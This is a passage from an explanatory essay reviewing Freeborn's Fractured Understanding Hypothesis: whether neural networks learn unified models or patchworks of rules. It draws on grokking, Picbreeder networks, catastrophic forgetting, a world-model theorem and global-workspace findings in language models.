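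These networks fall short in different ways. The orbit network has no output for the force, the taxi network sometimes tracks its location incorrectly even though its map is fairly good, and FourCastNet fails on storms much stronger than those it trained on.

The cases are hard to compare because the evidence is best for the smallest target. Researchers can describe in detail how a network adds numbers modulo 113, but they know much less about how FourCastNet forecasts a storm's strength. Networks with larger targets may look more fragmented partly because a mechanism that nobody has worked out can look like a patchwork.

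### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn argues that deep learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers, often have real understanding but that it usually consists of locally reliable pieces without a common principle. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis and describes five forms of fragmentation:

- Symbolic misalignment: the quantities that a network calculates with don't match the natural variables of the target.
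- Non-reducibility: the network uses a patchwork of separate rules instead of a few general principles.
- Local fracturing: a small, irrelevant change moves an input from one piece of the patchwork to another, and the network behaves very differently.
- Proxy-dependent fragmentation: the network relies on a regularity that holds only in its training data. Gary Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers, and it failed on odd ones.
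- Representational fragmentation: the network mixes independent factors together across many units, so they are difficult to separate or reuse.

Not all of these cases involve separate pieces. The rotation algorithm for modular addition uses sines and cosines, which few people would think of when adding, but it treats every sum the same way. Similarly, a network that calls every animal on grass a cow relies on a proxy, but it applies a single rule to every picture. Evidence that a network uses unexpected variables or shortcuts therefore doesn't always show that it uses a patchwork of separate rules.

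Local fracturing also needs a better explanation than Freeborn gives. He attributes it to the flat pieces that make up the function many networks compute. But these pieces join without gaps, so the output changes slope where they meet and does not jump in value. The final answer can change suddenly only if a piece is very steep or two answers have nearly equal scores.

Freeborn suggests that fractured understanding may be one cause of the "jagged frontier", a term that Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced for AI's uneven abilities. The best models outperform people on some difficult tasks and fail on others that people find easy. But uneven ability alone isn't good evidence of fractured understanding. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than people do and can't do most other things, yet it multiplies by a single general method. As Freeborn acknowledges, a more basic explanation is that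 networks differ from people in design and training, so we should expect their abilities to differ too.

### Why a patchwork might be the default

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn explains fragmentation by comparing networks to students preparing for an arithmetic test. One student memorises sums, so knowing that 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't help her with 8 + 5. Another has learned to line up the digits and carry, which works for any sum. A third can also explain why carrying works. Freeborn argues that networks often resemble the first student because patchwork solutions are available, networks reach them early in training, and the solutions are stable once training error is low.

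There is strong evidence that networks can memorise their training data. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on examples with random labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can get them all right only by storing them, and these networks did. This is less surprising given that storing one of ten random labels for each of 50,000 pictures takes about 166,000 bits, while a network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million. But networks of the same design also did well on new examples when the researchers trained them on the true labels. So the experiment shows that these networks can memorise, but not that they usually do so when the data contain a pattern.

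The evidence that training finds patchworks early is mixed. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, and Freeborn argues that these can fit each part of the data separately long before they produce a rule for all of it. Grokking fits this description, and so do the heuristics that researchers found in the earliest saved version of Pythia that was good at arithmetic. However, the network that learned addition with a modulus of 401 found the general rule straight away. Freeborn also cites shortcuts, which show that training finds easy solutions first. But a shortcut is often a single rule that is simpler than the correct one, rather than a patchwork.

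Freeborn considers stability the most important of the three. Once a patchwork fits the training data, the training goal does little to change the network unless there is some further pressure, such as weight decay. But some networks grok without weight decay, perhaps because the training method itself favours simpler solutions. Freeborn mentions this as a possible explanation of double descent, in which the error on new cases falls as networks get larger, rises as they become just large enough to fit all their training data, and then falls again.

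The stability argument also assumes that training error gets close to zero. It did for modular addition, where the network trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times. But the random-walk taxi network went through its data only once, and large language models usually train on far more text than they can memorise. Their training error stays well above zero, so a better model of the target could still reduce it. A language model might still keep a patchwork for arithmetic, because better arithmetic would improve only a tiny share of its predictions.

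Freeborn concludes that networks can reach a unified solution, but generally only when there is sustained pressure towards simplicity and the target has a simple regularity that the network can represent. He calls this the conditionality thesis. Modular addition met both conditions, but he thinks arithmetic in language models lacks the pressure. However, developers commonly use weight decay for language models too, so the difference would have to be in how much pressure there is on arithmetic in particular.

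Freeborn also blames the way language models split numbers into pieces. That cannot explain the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found, because the models they studied represented each number in the tests as a single symbol.

If Freeborn is right, making a network larger won't be enough to unify it. He recommends training that keeps favoring simplicity, or designs that make a patchwork less likely. For example, engineers can build a physical symmetry or a conservation law into a network so that it doesn't have to learn the same fact separately for each situation.

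### Unification and explanation

Freeborn takes his idea of unification from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that science increases understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of reasoning. This reduces the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. The best set of patterns is the one that best balances using few patterns with covering many phenomena.

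Ioannis Votsis offers a test of whether a theory is unified, which is whether evidence for one part supports the others. If A and B are parts of a theory and E is evidence for A, the parts are connected when

P(B | E) > P(B)

For example, measuring how far a ball falls in two seconds can support EQUATION's prediction for three seconds, because EQUATION uses the same formula for both times. The same measurement supports LOOK-UP's entry for two seconds but does not directly support its entry for three, because the entries are unconnected. Votsis calls a theory made of such unconnected parts "monstrous".

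Freeborn applies Votsis's test to networks. Before grokking, a correct answer to one sum is no reason to expect a correct answer to another, but afterwards the same algorithm produces both. He also describes this connection as knowing how the network will handle other cases, but the test has to be about whether the answers are right, not just whether we can predict them. A program that answers "strawberry" to every picture is completely predictable after one example, yet a correct answer for a strawberry doesn't make a correct answer for a raspberry any more likely.

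Kitcher's account is also central to a dispute about whether people can explain what neural networks do. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks of any complexity. Prasetya replied in 2022 that they had left out Kitcher's account, on which complexity does matter. Explaining a network's output requires following particular weights through the whole calculation. The resulting derivation is very complex and applies to essentially one trained network, while Newton's laws apply to cannonballs, planets and tides. Prasetya concluded that networks are not explainable on Kitcher's account.

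Erasmus and Brunet answered that a derivation that unifies less than another can still be an explanation, though it adds less understanding. They also argued that the methods researchers use to study networks are unifying, because the same methods work on many networks. Their first answer is better, because a method of investigation is not an explanation. A microscope, for example, works on every kind of tissue but doesn't give us a common theory of tissues.

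Freeborn thinks both sides are partly right, since typical networks are patchworks but some learn general structures. He adds that neither side identifies when each outcome occurs, and offers the conditionality thesis as an answer. The thesis works well for modular addition, where one short derivation explains all 12,769 answers. The derivation also explains other networks trained on the same task, though with different frequencies.

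However, Freeborn's thesis is about whether a network's own model of its target is unified, while the dispute is about whether people can explain the network's outputs in a unified way. The answers can differ. LOOK-UP has a completely fragmented model of falling, yet we can explain every output by saying that it finds the time in a table and returns the distance next to it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

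*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar hypothesis about the internal states of networks. Its Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed goal tends to make its representations both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal alternative, a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent factors apart.

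Researchers compared two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws the whole picture. Researchers can also plot the activity of any internal unit at every point to see how the network builds up the picture.

One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a program produced the next generation by varying the networks that drew the chosen pictures. Visitors had no set target, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by keeping the same arrangement of units, starting with random weights and training it in the usual way to match the Picbreeder skull.

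The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the other network, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing a weight only distorts the picture. Two other pictures gave similar results. The difference also appeared when changing random combinations of weights, so it probably doesn't depend on which weights were examined.

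The experiment shows that two networks can have the same outputs and very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about how training usually works. The trained network was trained on every point it would have to draw, so there were no new cases where a representation of symmetry would have helped. The Picbreeder network, by contrast, descended from networks that people had chosen partly because their variations were interesting. The fixed goal may also matter more than the training method. In earlier work, the program behind Picbreeder produced larger networks when researchers gave it a picture to copy.

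Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. They regard this as clear evidence that it used different methods for objects and animals. GPT-3 could instead have used one method for both, but with worse information from the animal sentence. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that better answers could hide the fracture without removing it.

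#### Learning something new

If the difference between the two skull networks matters, it should affect how they learn. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this. Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a network to lose old abilities when it trains on new data. They began with the function y = |x|, which rises with the same slope on both sides of zero. A unified network can represent it as

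f(x) = k(max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

where k starts at 1 and controls the slope on both sides. The researchers trained networks on positive numbers only, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one, and repeated the cycle many times. They then measured the error on negative numbers.

The unified networks forgot substantially less than ordinary ones, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage in a test with pictures. But the advantage depended on training that suited the network, and even a unified network could lose its symmetry if the new slope was too different from the old one.

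These results may tell us more about entanglement than about fracture. Suppose a network has a separate weight for each side:

f(x) = a max(0, x) + b max(0, −x)

This network is fractured because it represents the slope twice. Yet training it on positive numbers changes only a, so it would forget nothing about negative numbers. It would still have to learn any new slope twice, once for each side.

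### Competence and world models

A theorem sets limits on how patchy the abilities of a very competent agent can be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They assume that

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe its state fully;
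- the next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that stay the same over time;
- every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from;
- the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, someone who knows only how the agent acts can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

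|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the agent might choose between making an action succeed at least 30 times in 50 attempts and making it succeed fewer than 30 times. A competent agent will generally choose the more likely outcome, so we can infer the action's probability of success from the agent's choices at different thresholds.

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If it can handle goals of 51 steps, the estimate of P is off by at most about 0.105. With 501 steps, the limit falls to about 0.033. But if P is 0.01, the limit at 51 steps is 0.021, more than twice P itself, so even a very competent agent may have a poor model of rare events.

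This is evidence that an agent could not be highly competent across all such goals while lacking information about large parts of its environment, but it is not evidence that the agent's model is unified. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, and their method extracts it from the agent's choices, not from its internal states. A huge table listing a good action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem.

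The theorem also doesn't cover most of the networks in the six cases, because they predict what comes next rather than pursue a range of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities, even if those choices are perfect. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Othello-GPT has a world model, and the evidence for one has to come from experiments.

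### Shared structure in language models

Large language models also show signs of shared internal structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 both in a written sum and in a journal reference. Kumar and colleagues inferred the opposite about GPT-3.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a more general kind of sharing, using an idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a shared workspace makes a small amount of information available to all of them.

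To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers measured how a small change in an internal state affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the internal state at that layer and h_final is the state at the last layer. They averaged over positions in the text and over 1,000 texts to find what a state tends to make the model say in general, not just in one context. The result turns an internal state into a list of words. When they asked the model to count to five while reflecting deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

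The researchers found that many parts of the model read from and write to this small set of representations. When they suppressed the set, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it had difficulty with more complex reasoning. These results are some evidence against Beckmann and Queloz's view that language models show little sign of central control.

But several heuristics could pass their results through the workspace in a shared format and still follow unrelated rules. Most of the model's features also lie outside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model works like a brain, since information passes through its layers only once for each word and the model has no clearly separate input processors. Two outside researchers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* several rounds of discussion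 with one of the team, which led to changes in the report.

### Whether the hypothesis can be refuted

The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is hard to refute because Freeborn describes a tendency and allows for exceptions. He can explain a unified network by saying that the right conditions were present, and a patchwork by saying that they were absent. These explanations are circular unless researchers measure the conditions before they examine the network.

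Researchers could test the thesis by training the same network on the same data with different amounts of pressure towards simplicity and predicting in advance which versions will find a general rule. Grokking experiments that vary the strength of weight decay come close to this test, and they support the claim that such pressure helps networks find a general rule.

We can also test for fracture by disabling part of a model. If the model uses one mechanism to add both pencils and chickens, disabling the part that adds pencils should impair its ability to add chickens about as much. If it uses two, the harm should be mostly limited to pencils. This test gives better evidence than a difference in test scores, because it can reveal a fracture in a model that answers every question correctly. It could also show that a model with uneven scores has only one mechanism.

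#### Human understanding

Freeborn accepts that much human understanding is also piecemeal. Chess grandmasters rely largely on recognising patterns and usually think only a few moves ahead, yet we don't deny that they understand chess. If piecemeal understanding can count as understanding in a grandmaster, it can count in a network too. So when a network's understanding is fragmented, we should limit what we say it understands rather than deny that it understands anything.

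People may differ from networks in how they deal with fragmentation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people can reorganise what they have learned without new data, for example by realising that two maps show the same place. People also tend to ignore material they are not ready for. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, whereas a language model is trained on both at once, so it might develop separate arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse. This is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that much is unknown about how people deal with fragmentation, and they don't compare people and models on the same task.

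#### From small networks to large ones

Freeborn compares modular addition to a model organism, like the fruit flies that biologists study because they are easy to examine. He thinks the same three forces operate in larger networks, though he doesn't claim that most tasks resemble modular addition. Kumar and colleagues similarly treat the skull as an analogy for everything a language model can do.

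The analogy with language models is weakest on the pressure towards unification. The skull network had to reproduce one fixed picture, and the modular addition network had far more capacity than it needed to memorise its training pairs. A language model has to handle a vast range of new texts with a limited number of weights, so reusing the same mechanism in many places is often efficient. This pressure towards simplicity doesn't depend on weight decay. But a large model also has room for many mechanisms, and some tasks come up only rarely, so patchworks can still form easily.

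Small networks can therefore show that a patchwork or a general rule is possible, but not how common either is in large models. Studies of large models have found both, sometimes in the same model.
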